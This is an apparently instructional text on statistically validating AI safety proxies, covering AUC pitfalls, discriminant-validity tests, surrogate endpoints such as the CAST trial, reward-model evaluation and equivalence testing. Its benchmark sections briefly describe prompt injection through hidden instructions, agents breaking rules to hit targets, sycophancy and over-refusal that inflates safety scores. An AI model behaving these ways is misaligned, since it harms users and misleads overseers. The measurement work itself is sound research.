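Combining cases from different places can create an association that exists in none of them. Suppose the team drives 1,000 runs in each of two buildings. In the cluttered building, 20% of runs end in contact and the detector flags 80% of runs. In the tidy building, 2% end in contact and it flags 10%. Within each building, the detector flags runs with and without contact at the same rate, so the AUC is 0.5. In the combined data, it flags 74% of the runs with contact and 41% of those without, which gives an AUC of 0.66. The AUC is higher only because both contact and flags are more common in the cluttered building.

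Pooling can also hide a real association. Suppose instead that within each building, every contact scores higher than every safe run, but brighter light in the tidy building raises all of its scores above those from the cluttered one. The AUC is 1 in each building but 0.50 in the combined data, because the 200 contacts in the cluttered building all score below the 980 safe runs in the tidy one.

Comparing violating and safe cases only within the same building avoids both errors. The pooled result still matters if the robot will use one threshold everywhere. In the second example, no single threshold would work well in both buildings, even though a separate threshold for each would separate the cases perfectly.

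### Narrow ranges and the constraint boundary

A correlation usually falls when the cases are all alike. Suppose predicted and measured clearance have a correlation of 0.8 over all routes, but predicted clearance varies only half as much among the routes the planner approves. If the relation is a straight line with even scatter, the correlation among approved routes is

0.8 × 0.5 / √(1 − 0.8² + 0.8² × 0.5²) ≈ 0.55

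The prediction is no less accurate on those routes than before. There is just less variation for it to explain.

On the three nearly saturated datasets that Stewart and colleagues examined, the average pass rate was between 92% and 94%. If such a dataset had 100 prompts, the measured pass rate of a system with a true rate of 93% would have a standard error of about 2.6 percentage points, so small gaps between systems could easily be noise. Stewart and colleagues note that a saturated dataset may still work well for weaker models.

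A test set of extreme cases can make a proxy look better than it is. Nearly any detector can separate a detailed bomb recipe from a question about gardening, so a high AUC on such cases is weak evidence of how well it handles difficult ones. The team therefore has to report results by region, such as type of corridor or category of harm, and above all for cases near the constraint boundary.

Suppose 40 of 100 violating routes and 500 of 9,900 safe ones pass within a few centimetres of the limit. The score correctly orders every pair of one violating and one safe route, except when both lie in this narrow band, where it orders them at random. There are 40 × 500 = 20,000 such pairs, and it gets half of them wrong. The overall AUC is 1 − 10,000/990,000, or about 0.99, even though the score can't separate safe from violating routes in the band that contains 40% of the violations.

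The team should define the boundary region by measured clearance, or by an expert's rating for text. If it uses the proxy score instead, it will miss violations that the proxy confidently rated as safe. Some drop in AUC near the boundary is normal because the cases there are similar. The drop is acceptable if the remaining errors fit within the safety buffer.

### An interval for AUC when violations are few

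Splitting the results leaves few violations in each region, so each AUC needs a confidence interval. Hanley and McNeil published a widely used approximation in 1982. For an AUC of A, with v violating and s safe cases, the variance is

[ A(1 − A) + (v − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (s − 1)(Q₂ − A²) ] / (v × s)

where Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A).

With A = 0.90, 10 violations and 990 safe cases, the standard error is about 0.065. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives 0.77 to 1.03, which is impossible because an AUC can't exceed 1. The calculation works better in log odds:

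- log odds of the AUC: ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.20
- standard error in log odds: 0.065/(0.90 × 0.10) ≈ 0.73
- interval in log odds: 0.77 to 3.62
- interval for the AUC: 0.68 to 0.97

The true AUC could therefore be mediocre or excellent. Ten times as many safe cases would barely narrow this interval, but 100 violations and 9,900 safe cases would narrow it to 0.85–0.93.

A bootstrap that resamples violating and safe cases separately avoids the formula's assumptions about how the scores are distributed. If several cases come from one corridor, the team should resample whole corridors. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* similarly resamples whole families of language models, because related models tend to score alike.

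When the observed AUC is exactly 1, both methods give an interval of zero width, even if there were only five violations. Reporting the detection rate at a threshold fixed beforehand is less misleading. If the proxy catches all five violations, the exact 95% interval for that rate is 48% to 100%.

### Checking that the score doesn't predict something else

A score can have a good AUC because it measures something that often accompanies violations. Suppose collisions are more common in dim corridors. A score that measures only darkness will predict collisions fairly well, but it will rate an empty dim corridor as dangerous and a crowded bright one as safe.

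Social scientists use two criteria to check whether a measure captures what it is meant to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies them to language models. *Convergent validity* means that measures of the same thing correlate with each other. *Discriminant validity* means that they correlate more with each other than with measures of other things. For a safety proxy, discriminant validity requires the score to predict the intended outcome better than an unwanted one.

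*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) turns this requirement into a statistical test. The test assumes that the score predicts the unwanted outcome at least as well as an intended one unless the data show otherwise.

1. Choose the unwanted outcome and one or more intended outcomes before looking at the results.
2. On a separate calibration set, convert the score into a probability for each outcome. Coston uses Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from score to probability.
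3. On the evaluation set, calculate a loss for each case and each outcome. The loss is a penalty for the gap between the predicted probability and what happened, such as log loss or the Brier score.
4. If there is one intended outcome, subtract its loss from the unwanted outcome's loss in each case and apply a one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test to the differences. If there are several, rank the losses within each case, then check whether the unwanted outcome's average rank is worse than it would be after random shuffling.
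5. If the p-value is below the chosen limit, conclude that the score predicts the intended outcomes better. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because the sample may have been too small.

When there are several models or several unwanted outcomes, Holm's correction keeps the overall chance of a false pass within the limit.

Coston applied the test to models that predict law students' first-year grades from admission test scores and earlier grades. The intended outcomes were first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam. The basic model passed the test for gender, which it predicted worse than all three intended outcomes for 45.7% of students. It did not pass for race, which it predicted better than all three for 91% of students. A version trained to remove information about race didn't pass either, although it would have passed a simple comparison of correlations. Without the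 calibration step, both models would have passed for race.

The second application tested COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict reoffending. The test could not show that COMPAS predicts re-arrest better than it predicts being under 25. The comparison with race was also inconclusive, because its p-value of 0.0255 was just above Holm's limit of 0.025.

Coston recalibrates the score for each outcome so that differences in loss won't merely reflect differences in base rates. But calibration doesn't fully achieve this, because log loss is lower for very rare or very common outcomes even when the score is uninformative. Suppose 1% of robot runs end in contact and half take place in dim corridors. After calibration, a score made of random noise gives every run a 1% chance of contact and a 50% chance of being in a dim corridor. Its average log loss is 0.056 for contact and 0.693 for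 dim corridors. With enough runs, the test would falsely indicate that the noise predicts contact better than it predicts dim corridors. This is a serious weakness for testing safety proxies, because violations are usually rare.

Base rates also affect how to read Coston's results. In the law school data, 93% of students were recorded as white, so for most students even random noise would predict race with a smaller loss than it would predict grades. The AUCs, which do not depend on base rates, support the same conclusion, at 0.89 for race and 0.63 for first-year grades. The COMPAS result for age is less certain because the AUCs were nearly equal (0.70 for re-arrest and 0.69 for age) and far fewer defendants were under 25 than were re-arrested. A team with a rare outcome can compare the two AUCs on the same cases instead of comparing losses, using a paired bootstrap for the difference.

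### Safety scores that track general capability

When the cases are whole AI systems, a common unwanted influence on the proxy is general capability, since more capable models score higher on many kinds of tests. Ren and colleagues measured how closely safety scores track capability. They took the results of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks and calculated the first principal component, the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most. They used this as each model's capability score, and it captured about 71% of the variation in the results. After orienting every safety score so that higher meant safer, they calculated the rank correlation between capability scores and scores on each safety benchmark.

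Scores on ETHICS, a test of everyday moral knowledge, had a correlation of 0.82 with model capability. The correlation was 0.81 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with each other. Tests that used jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) had correlations with capability between −0.28 and −0.43. The correlation was −0.67 for sycophancy, the tendency to repeat a user's preferred answer, so more capable models tended to be more sycophantic. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were strongly correlated with capability.

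If a benchmark's scores correlate highly with capability, a developer could raise the score simply by training a larger model, and the score may add little to what a capability test already shows. The benchmark isn't necessarily wrong, though, because some safety properties may improve with capability. Ren and colleagues point out that a low correlation isn't enough to make a benchmark good, since random scores would have one too.

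*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, a later study of newer models, compared 56 benchmarks on 53 models. It found that accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, correlates more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that developers report for a new commercial model. The study also found that safety benchmarks with the same stated purpose often correlate only weakly with each other, so capability can't be the main influence on all of them.

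*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed the scores of 134 models on eight safety benchmarks and found that three underlying factors explained 77% of the variation. One was how readily a model refuses. Scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which reward refusing harmful requests, correlated at 0.89. Both correlated at about −0.7 with scores on OR-Bench-Hard, which penalises refusing harmless requests that look harmful. A developer could therefore improve a model's HarmBench and SORRY-Bench scores by making it refuse more requests, whether or not they are harmful.

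A proxy's correlation with capability can also depend on the metric. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, balanced accuracy on R-Judge had a rank correlation of 0.71 with MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The share of safe records correctly cleared, calculated from the same answers, had a correlation of only 0.16 with MMLU. That correlation had been 0.85 across the first nine models, which shows that correlations across a few models can be unreliable.

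One way to separate safety from capability is to remove the part of each score that capability predicts, then correlate what remains. Across 19 models, scores on AgentHarm, which tests whether AI agents carry out harmful tasks, still had a correlation of 0.72 with scores on a separate jailbreak test after adjusting for general knowledge. The interval was wide (0.17 to 0.97), but the result suggests that AgentHarm measures something beyond knowledge. It doesn't show that AgentHarm measures safety in general, because both tests measure compliance with harmful requests.

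### Whether agent safety benchmarks agree

Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, tested 12 models on four benchmarks. Besides AgentHarm, they used AgentDojo and InjecAgent, which test whether an agent follows malicious instructions hidden in the data it reads, and ODCV-Bench, which tests whether an agent breaks ethical or legal rules to meet a performance target.

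Kendall's W measures overall agreement between the rankings and is 1 if they are all identical. For the 11 models with complete results, W was 0.10 (p = 0.94). Four unrelated rankings without ties would give 0.25 on average, so there is no sign of agreement. GPT-5.4 was among the safest models on AgentHarm, with a harm score of 0.04, but on AgentDojo the hidden instructions succeeded against it every time. Grok 4.20 had the worst score on AgentHarm (0.74) and the best on AgentDojo, where 40% of attacks against it succeeded.

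These reversals are more likely to come from the benchmarks measuring different risks than from random variation between test items. Within AgentDojo, the models ranked similarly in four of the five simulated workplaces, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.92. If the benchmarks do measure different risks, their disagreement doesn't make any of them invalid.

Scores on AgentDojo and InjecAgent should agree, since both test hidden instructions. But 10 of the 11 models with complete results scored 0.00 on InjecAgent and the other scored 0.02, a range too narrow to show whether they do. Li and colleagues' results are good evidence against using one agent benchmark as a stand-in for general safety. A team that needs a proxy for resistance to hidden instructions would have to compare these two benchmarks again, using harder attacks that produce a wider range of scores.

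## Testing whether improving the proxy improves the outcome

As with chatbots A and B earlier, a proxy that separates harmful from harmless cases within each system can still favour the more harmful one. Suppose a developer updates a chatbot, and a harm classifier then scores 80% of its answers as "safe", up from 50%. Experts label a random sample of answers from each version:

| | Old version | New version |
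|---|---|---|
| Share of answers scored "safe" | 50% | 80% |
| Harmful among those scored "safe" | 2% | 8% |
| Harmful among the rest | 10% | 12% |
| Harmful overall | 6% | 8.8% |

The overall harm rate is 6% in the old version (0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 10%) and 8.8% in the new one (0.8 × 8% + 0.2 × 12%). In both versions, answers scored "safe" are less often harmful than the rest, so the classifier's scores have some association with harm in individual answers (AUC is 0.68 in the old version and 0.54 in the new one). The update improved the proxy, but harm rose by almost half, which statisticians call the *surrogate paradox*.

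A team that tested the classifier only on the old version would have expected the opposite. If the harm rates in the two groups had stayed at 2% and 10%, the new version would have had an overall rate of 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10% = 3.6%. But the update may have made the chatbot more polite and also more willing to answer dangerous questions. If rude answers were more often harmful in the old version, the classifier could have learned to treat politeness as a sign of safety. Its scores would then improve because the answers were more polite, while the chatbot's greater willingness to answer dangerous questions caused more harm.

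### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

The best-known real case comes from cardiology. People who have many extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppress those beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether the drugs saved lives.

CAST enrolled patients who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra heartbeats an hour. Doctors first tried up to three drugs on each patient and randomised only those whose extra beats a drug had suppressed. By March 1989 that was 1,727 of 2,309 patients, or 75%. Each then received either that drug or a placebo. The trial therefore began comparing deaths only after a drug had improved the proxy in every randomised patient.

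The trial stopped two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, early. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) gives the final count after an average of 10 months: 63 of 755 patients on these drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%). This is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. According to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010), 90% of the treated patients were alive after a year, compared with 95% of those on placebo. Deaths from arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, were 3.6 times as common with treatment (95% interval 1.7 to 7.9).

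*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, gives that last figure and argues that doctors have applied the result too broadly, to heart conditions that CAST did not study. Likewise, an AI proxy that fails for one kind of change or one group of users may still work for another, but the team needs outcome data from that other setting to find out.

A smaller trial shows how deaths can make a proxy look better. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* re-examines a six-week study of lorcainide, another drug for irregular heartbeats. Nine of 48 patients on the drug died, compared with one of 47 on placebo. At week six, 2 of 24 patients on the drug had severe arrhythmias, compared with 13 of 34 on placebo. But those figures exclude patients without heart recordings at that point, who made up half of the lorcainide group. If the patients with the worst arrhythmias were the ones who died,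 the drug group's rate of severe arrhythmias would fall even if the drug didn't suppress them.

A robot team can make the same mistake by averaging risk scores only over completed runs. This would exclude a planner's most dangerous runs, the ones that end early in a crash, so the average has to include every run that started.

### Prentice's criteria

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed the first formal definition of a valid surrogate. As Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision-making*, explain, he required that a test for a treatment effect on the surrogate also be a valid test for an effect on the true outcome. Bujkiewicz, Thompson and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian meta-analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process*, list four criteria that researchers use to check this:

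1. The treatment changes the surrogate.
2. The treatment changes the outcome.
3. The surrogate predicts the outcome.
4. The surrogate accounts for the whole effect of the treatment on the outcome.

Prentice wrote the fourth criterion for survival times:

λ(t | S, Z) = λ(t | S)

Here λ is the risk of the event at time t, S is the surrogate's history up to then, and Z is the treatment. Once S is known, Z must add no information about the risk. For the chatbot, this means answers with the same score must be equally likely to cause harm in both versions. But answers scored "safe" are harmful 2% of the time in the old version and 8% in the new one, so the chatbot doesn't meet this condition.

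A linear model gives the size of the failure:

remaining effect = β − γα

The update raised harm by β = 2.8 percentage points in total. It also raised the share of "safe" answers by α = 0.30. In the old version, a "safe" score was associated with 8 points less harm (γ = −8), so we would expect this rise to lower harm by 8 × 0.30 = 2.4 points. The remaining effect, which the scores did not capture, is 2.8 − (−2.4) = 5.2 points. The fourth criterion requires this remainder to be zero.

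The criterion is hard to verify because it requires showing that there is no difference. Sofeu and Rondeau (2020), in *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints*, note that a single trial usually has too little data for this. Suppose experts label 500 answers from each version of another chatbot. They find harm in 5 of the 250 answers scored "safe" in the old version and in 16 of 400 in the new one. The rate has doubled from 2% to 4%, but a standard test of two proportions gives p ≈ 0.16. The team needs an equivalence test, because treating this result as proof of no difference would mean accepting a classifier that may be missing twice as much harm as before.

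Even a clear pass applies only to the change the team tested. The next update may affect harm in a way the classifier doesn't measure. In *Statistical validation of surrogate outcome measures*, Buyse (2011) suggests that Prentice's definition may have made researchers too pessimistic about whether any surrogate could qualify.

Another approach, *principal stratification*, compares outcomes among patients whose surrogate would be the same with or without the treatment. If the treatment still changes their outcome, it must be working through something other than the surrogate. Doctors can't identify these patients directly, because each patient is either treated or not. A chatbot team, however, can send the same prompt to both versions. Suppose both answers score "safe" on 1,000 prompts, and experts judge 20 of the old answers and 80 of the new ones harmful. The scores are identical, so they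 can't explain the 60 additional harmful answers. A chatbot can answer the same prompt differently each time, so the team should sample several answers per prompt before drawing conclusions about particular prompts.

### Comparing effects across many trials

Most later work addresses the less demanding question of trial-level surrogacy, which is how well a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the outcome. Buyse contrasts this with *individual-level association*, which is between the surrogate and the outcome in individual patients. These correspond to system-level and case-level association in AI, respectively. Measuring trial-level surrogacy usually requires many trials, or one large trial that researchers can divide into units such as countries.

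The basic method has four steps:

1. For each past trial i, estimate the treatment's effect on the surrogate, αᵢ, and on the outcome, βᵢ.
2. Fit a line across the trials, βᵢ = a + bαᵢ + error, allowing for the uncertainty in each estimate.
3. Calculate the trial-level R², which is the share of the variation in outcome effects that the surrogate effects explain.
4. Hide the outcome effect of one trial, predict it from the surrogate effect and the other trials, and check whether the observed effect lies inside the prediction interval. Repeat this for every trial.

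Bujkiewicz and colleagues use the fourth step to check predictions directly. They widen each interval to include the sampling error of the hidden estimate, because even a perfect prediction of the true effect would differ from the observed one. With 95% intervals, the observed effect should fall outside the interval in about one trial in 20.

It is not obvious how high R² has to be. Some agencies, including Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care, have set cut-offs, but Weir and Taylor argue that the context matters too. Sofeu and Rondeau point out that unless R² is exactly 1, predictions from the surrogate remain uncertain however large the new trial is. If the trial measures the outcome directly, making it larger can keep reducing the uncertainty.

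The *surrogate threshold effect* is easier to use in a decision. It is the smallest effect on the surrogate for which the predicted effect on the outcome is distinguishable from zero. On a plot, it is where the edge of the prediction interval crosses zero.

Suppose a team has expert labels for 10 past updates to a chatbot, each compared with its own control version. The changes in the classifier's flag rate average zero and have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The fitted line is

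change in harm rate = 0.5 × change in flag rate

and the updates scatter around it with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. R² is about 0.76, which many teams would find reassuring.

If the line were known exactly, a 95% prediction interval would extend 1.96 × 0.6 ≈ 1.18 points either way. The flag rate would have to fall by 1.18/0.5 ≈ 2.4 points before the whole interval lay below zero. But 10 updates leave the line itself uncertain. With x as the fall in the flag rate, the full condition is

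0.5x = 2.31 × 0.6 × √(1 + 1/10 + x²/36)

The multiplier is 2.31 rather than 1.96 because there are so few updates, and 36 is the sum of the squared changes in flag rate. The solution is x ≈ 3.3 points, so only an unusually large improvement in the proxy would be good evidence that harm had fallen at all. For a typical update, the team would still need outcome labels.

Few teams will have such a history unless they start collecting it early. In *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024) report that 17% to 78% of trials use a surrogate as the main outcome, depending on the field and definition. They advise researchers to consider recording the target outcome as well, even when the trial is too small to detect an effect on it, because the data can help validate the surrogate later. An AI team can do the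 same by labelling a random sample of outcomes from every update it tests, including those it rejects.

### Using AI systems as the trials

In the simplest version of this test for AI, each system is one data point, and the team compares systems' proxy scores with their measured violation rates. Testing more cases per system makes each point more precise, but the number of systems still limits how much the team can learn about the relation between score and violation rate.

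Suppose the correlation is 0.7 across 10 systems. Fisher's method gives an interval:

- transformed correlation: ½ ln(1.7/0.3) ≈ 0.867
- standard error: 1/√(10 − 3) ≈ 0.378
- 95% interval after transforming back: about 0.13 to 0.92

The proxy might account for anywhere from 2% to 85% of the differences in violation rates (R²). Labelling another 100,000 answers from the same 10 systems would not resolve this uncertainty. If the same correlation came from 50 systems, its interval would be 0.52 to 0.82.

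Even this interval is too narrow if the systems are related. Ten chatbots may include four sizes of one model and three versions of another, trained on much the same data. If the 10 systems carry only as much information as five independent ones, the interval becomes −0.48 to 0.98, which doesn't establish that the correlation is positive. Resampling whole model families in a bootstrap helps, but it is unreliable with only three or four families.

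Comparing finished systems also lacks the random assignment that, in a medical trial, makes the two groups alike apart from the treatment. Two companies' chatbots differ in size, training data and general capability, any of which may affect both the proxy and the violation rate. A team can get closer to a trial by using pairs of versions that differ by one change, such as a new safety filter or a different training set, and comparing the changes in proxy score with the changes in violation rate across many pairs. Each pair should have its own sample from the control version. If five updates share one control sample that happens to contain too many violations, all five will look safer than they are.

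The pairs also have to resemble the decision the team faces. If the team tests the proxy on twenty changes to a filter, it will learn little about whether the proxy will track the effect of giving the chatbot web access.

### Do reward-model scores predict better chatbots?

Research on reward models tests system-level association across unusually many systems. A *reward model* scores a chatbot's answers, and developers usually train it to predict which of two answers people prefer. In *best-of-N sampling*, the chatbot writes N answers and returns the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the developer trains the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. Benchmarks measure how accurately a reward model picks the better answer, and developers use that accuracy as a proxy for how useful the reward model will be.

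Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested this proxy in *RewardBench 2*. On most of the benchmark's 1,865 prompts, the reward model has to pick the one correct answer out of four, in areas such as factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. They then used 113 reward models to choose among 16 answers from the same chatbot on seven other tests. The benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with the average result on those tests.

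They then used an algorithm called PPO to train a chatbot with each of 17 reward models. Before this training, the chatbot averaged 54.1 on nine tests.

| Reward models | Benchmark score | Chatbot after training |
|---|---|---|
| Nine with the same lineage and prompts as the chatbot | 49.8–68.7 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Three deliberately bad ones, trained on reversed preferences | 6.1–42.0 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Two trained only on different prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 57.0–58.5 |
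| Three built on a different model | 69.4–72.9 | 54.5–56.4 |

The three reward models with the highest benchmark scores were also the best three of the 17 in best-of-16 sampling, but training with them barely improved the chatbot. Among the nine matched models, a 19-point gap in benchmark score made almost no difference to training.

A single correlation would hide these differences. Across the 17 reward models, the published scores give a correlation of 0.72 between benchmark and training results, but −0.72 without the three deliberately bad models. For the same 14 models, the correlation between benchmark and best-of-16 results is 0.66. Very poor systems can therefore create a strong positive correlation that disappears or reverses among the systems a developer would seriously consider.

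Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good training. All 17 training runs started from the same chatbot, and they measured general performance without directly measuring harm. The experiment is still good evidence that a benchmark validated for selecting answers needs to be validated again before anyone uses it to choose a training target.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial explanation. A reward model's accuracy depends only on the order of its scores, but training also depends on how far apart the scores are for answers that the chatbot is likely to give. Suppose one reward model scores a bad, a mediocre and a good answer at 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, while another scores them at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9. Both have perfect accuracy, but training with the first pushes the chatbot only very weakly towards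 the good answer.

Razin and colleagues call this spread *reward variance*. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

when other quantities, such as answer length, stay the same. Cutting the variance to an eighth therefore doubles this minimum time. In a simplified setting, they also prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than one that ranks almost every pair wrongly, provided that the inaccurate one gives a high score to at least one good answer. Which reward model works best depends on the chatbot, since the spread depends on what that chatbot tends to write.

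To test this, they trained a small language model with five imperfect reward models and one that ranked every pair correctly but compressed the differences. A separate, high-quality reward model stood in for human judgement. The accurate but compressed model had a variance of 0.111, against 0.314 to 0.630 for the others, and it raised the true reward more slowly than less accurate models did. After one pass through the training data, the gain in true reward had these correlations with the properties of the reward models:

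| Property | Correlation with gain in true reward |
|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.83 |
| Accuracy on the chatbot's own answers | −0.28 |
| Accuracy on answers from other sources | −0.51 |
| Variance and accuracy combined | 0.94 |

The negative correlations for accuracy depend partly on including the compressed model, and Razin and colleagues say that other sets of reward models can give a different relation. With only six reward models, Fisher's method gives a confidence interval of about 0.07 to 0.98 for the 0.83 correlation. The proofs and the direct comparison are stronger evidence than these correlations.

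A reward model needs accuracy as well as variance. In a second experiment, with publicly available reward models, training against the one with the highest variance raised the proxy score most, but that model was inaccurate and the true reward did not improve accordingly. With longer training, the true reward can fall, so the proxy also needs testing under optimisation. For best-of-N sampling, by contrast, Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal, which fits the stronger correlation Malik and colleagues found there.

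A team that wants to train on a harm classifier should therefore measure its accuracy and the spread of its scores on answers from the chatbot it plans to train. Accuracy on other answers can be misleading. One of Razin and colleagues' reward models correctly ranked 76% of pairs of answers from an existing dataset, but only 59% of pairs from the chatbot to be trained.

### Choosing proxies from past online experiments

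Technology companies have more data for this kind of validation than most AI safety teams because they run thousands of randomised experiments, called *A/B tests*, in which different groups of users see different versions of a product. In *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025) describe how Netflix uses past tests to choose proxies for slow outcomes such as whether subscribers stay.

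A change can increase engagement without keeping subscribers, even though engaged users may be more likely to keep their subscriptions. Clickbait, for example, can raise clicks without making anyone stay. The company therefore needs to measure how effects on engagement correlate with effects on retention across changes, rather than how engagement correlates with retention across users.

Noise makes the two easy to confuse. If chance puts more enthusiastic users in the treatment group, both clicks and retention will look better there even if the treatment does nothing. Suppose the true effects on the proxy and the outcome are unrelated and both have a variance of 1 unit across experiments. Sampling error adds a variance of 2 units to each estimate, and the errors have a correlation of 0.5. The expected correlation between the estimated effects is then about

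(0 + 0.5 × 2) / (1 + 2) ≈ 0.33

Running more experiments of the same size would only make this wrong answer more precise. The same error can occur when a safety team measures a classifier's flag rate and the harm rate on the same set of answers. One remedy is to split the prompts at random and estimate the change in the proxy from one half and the change in harm from the other, so that the sampling errors are independent.

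Chou and colleagues use a version of this idea to compare decision rules, such as "launch the version with the higher proxy score". They divide the users in each past experiment into several parts. They apply the rule to the data from all but one part to choose a version, then use the remaining part to measure how that version affected the real outcome. They repeat this for each part and average the results over all experiments. Without the split, the same noise that made a version win would also inflate its estimated benefit, a bias known as the *winner's curse*. The split leaves a small bias in the other direction, because the rule uses slightly less data than it would in practice.

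Netflix applied the method to 123 past A/B tests, estimated that a new rule would have increased the total benefit by 33%, and then adopted the rule. The estimate depends on future changes resembling past ones.

A safety team could replay its own past updates in the same way and calculate how much harm each proxy-based rule would have allowed. It should look at individual decisions as well as the total. Suppose a rule would have approved 20 updates, of which 19 each reduced the violation rate by 0.1 percentage points and one raised it by 1.5 points. The net change is a reduction of 0.4 points, but the rule would have approved one update that made the system much more dangerous.

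## Equivalence testing with two one-sided tests

Developers often want to show that something has not changed, but an ordinary significance test can't support that claim. For example, a developer may want to show that a new version of a chatbot causes no more harm than the old one, or that a cheap grader gives the same violation rate as the experts it replaces.

### "No significant difference" doesn't mean "the same"

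In the earlier example, the harm rate doubled from 2% to 4%, but the difference was not significant (p ≈ 0.16) because the sample was small. With ten times as many labelled answers and the same rates, p would be about 0.00001. A team that hopes to find no difference therefore has an incentive to label as few answers as possible.

In *Replication of null results*, Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2024) criticise large replication projects for a similar mistake. Those projects counted a replication as successful if neither the original study nor the repeat found a significant effect, but researchers can almost always get that result by making both studies small. The error is common. In *Equivalence Tests*, Lakens (2017) looked at 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect", and almost all of them based that conclusion on a non-significant result.

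Researchers who compared generic drugs with the originals used to accept two drugs as equivalent if the difference was not significant and the study had an estimated power of at least 80%, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the equivalence margin. Schuirmann (1987), in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach*, showed that this rule can penalise precise data. In his example, the margin is 20 units and the measured difference is 10. A study with a standard error of 6 passes, but one with a standard error of 2 fails because its difference is significant, even though it gives much better evidence that the true difference is below 20.

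### How TOST works

TOST reverses the starting assumption. The team assumes that the two quantities differ by at least the margin Δ, and concludes equivalence only if the data reject this. A difference can be too large in either direction, so there are two null hypotheses:

- the true difference is −Δ or lower
- the true difference is +Δ or higher

If D is the observed difference and SE its standard error, the two test statistics are

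t₁ = (D + Δ) / SE

t₂ = (Δ − D) / SE

Each test statistic is the distance from the observed difference to one edge of the margin, measured in standard errors. With a 5% error rate and a large sample, both statistics must be at least 1.645 to conclude equivalence. Researchers usually report only the larger of the two one-sided p-values, because if it is below 0.05, the other must be too.

Suppose experts label 4,000 answers from each version of a chatbot, and 2.0% of the old answers and 2.3% of the new ones are harmful. The equivalence margin is 1 percentage point. The difference is 0.3 points with a standard error of 0.324, so t₁ = 1.3/0.324 ≈ 4.0 and t₂ = 0.7/0.324 ≈ 2.2. The larger p-value is 0.015, so the team can conclude that the two rates differ by less than 1 point.

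The team can also get this result from a confidence interval, concluding equivalence if the whole 90% interval for the difference lies inside the margin. In this example the interval runs from −0.23 to 0.83 points, so it fits between −1 and 1. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two tests allows a 5% error on its own side. The team doesn't need to correct for running two tests, because both must succeed. If the true difference is 1 point or more, a false pass requires the test on that side to wrongly reject its hypothesis, which happens at most 5% of the time.

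The studies in Schuirmann's example are small, so the cut-off is 1.81 instead of 1.645. t₂ is 10/6 ≈ 1.67 for the imprecise study and 10/2 = 5 for the precise one. Under TOST, therefore, the precise study shows equivalence and the imprecise one does not, which is the opposite of the result under the older rule.

A failed TOST doesn't prove that the quantities differ. If the team had labelled only 1,000 answers per version and found the same rates, the interval would run from −0.77 to 1.37 points. The new version might be just as safe as the old one or more than a point worse, and the team would need more labels to tell which.

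### When only one side matters

A release decision usually needs only one of the two tests. If an update lowers the harm rate from 3.0% to 1.8%, again with 4,000 answers per version, the 90% interval for the change runs from about −1.8 to −0.6 points. TOST with a 1-point margin fails because the harm rate may have fallen by more than 1 point, but that is no reason to reject the update.

*Non-inferiority* is the claim that a new version is not worse by more than Δ. For a harm rate, the team tries to reject only the hypothesis that the new rate is at least Δ higher than the old one. It uses t₂ alone, or checks that the upper end of the 90% interval is below Δ. For a rate where higher is better, such as the share of attacks a filter blocks, the margin is −Δ, and the team checks that the lower end of the interval is above it.

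Both sides matter when an error in either direction has serious consequences. A grader that reports too few violations leaves harm undetected, while one that reports too many may lead the team to block a safe system. Similarly, a chatbot that starts refusing less often may be helping with more harmful requests, and one that starts refusing more often may be turning away more harmless ones.

Non-inferiority testing can also let safety decline gradually. Suppose the margin is 1 percentage point and each new version has a harm rate 0.5 points higher than the last. Each version is within the margin of the one before it and, with enough data, will probably pass, but after five releases the harm rate will have risen from 2% to 4.5%. The team can prevent this by comparing every version with the same reference version and by setting an upper limit on the harm rate.

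### Choosing the margin

The margin should be the largest difference that would not change the decision. Schuirmann leaves this choice to experts in the subject, not to the statistician. For a chatbot that gives a million answers a month, a margin of 1 percentage point allows up to 10,000 more harmful answers. If the company would withdraw an update that caused 2,000 more, the margin has to be 0.2 percentage points.

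The same margin can be strict or lax depending on the base rate. If 0.5% of answers are harmful, an update that triples the rate to 1.5% still falls within a 2-point margin. When harm is rare, it is often better to state the margin as a ratio, such as "no more than 1.25 times the old rate".

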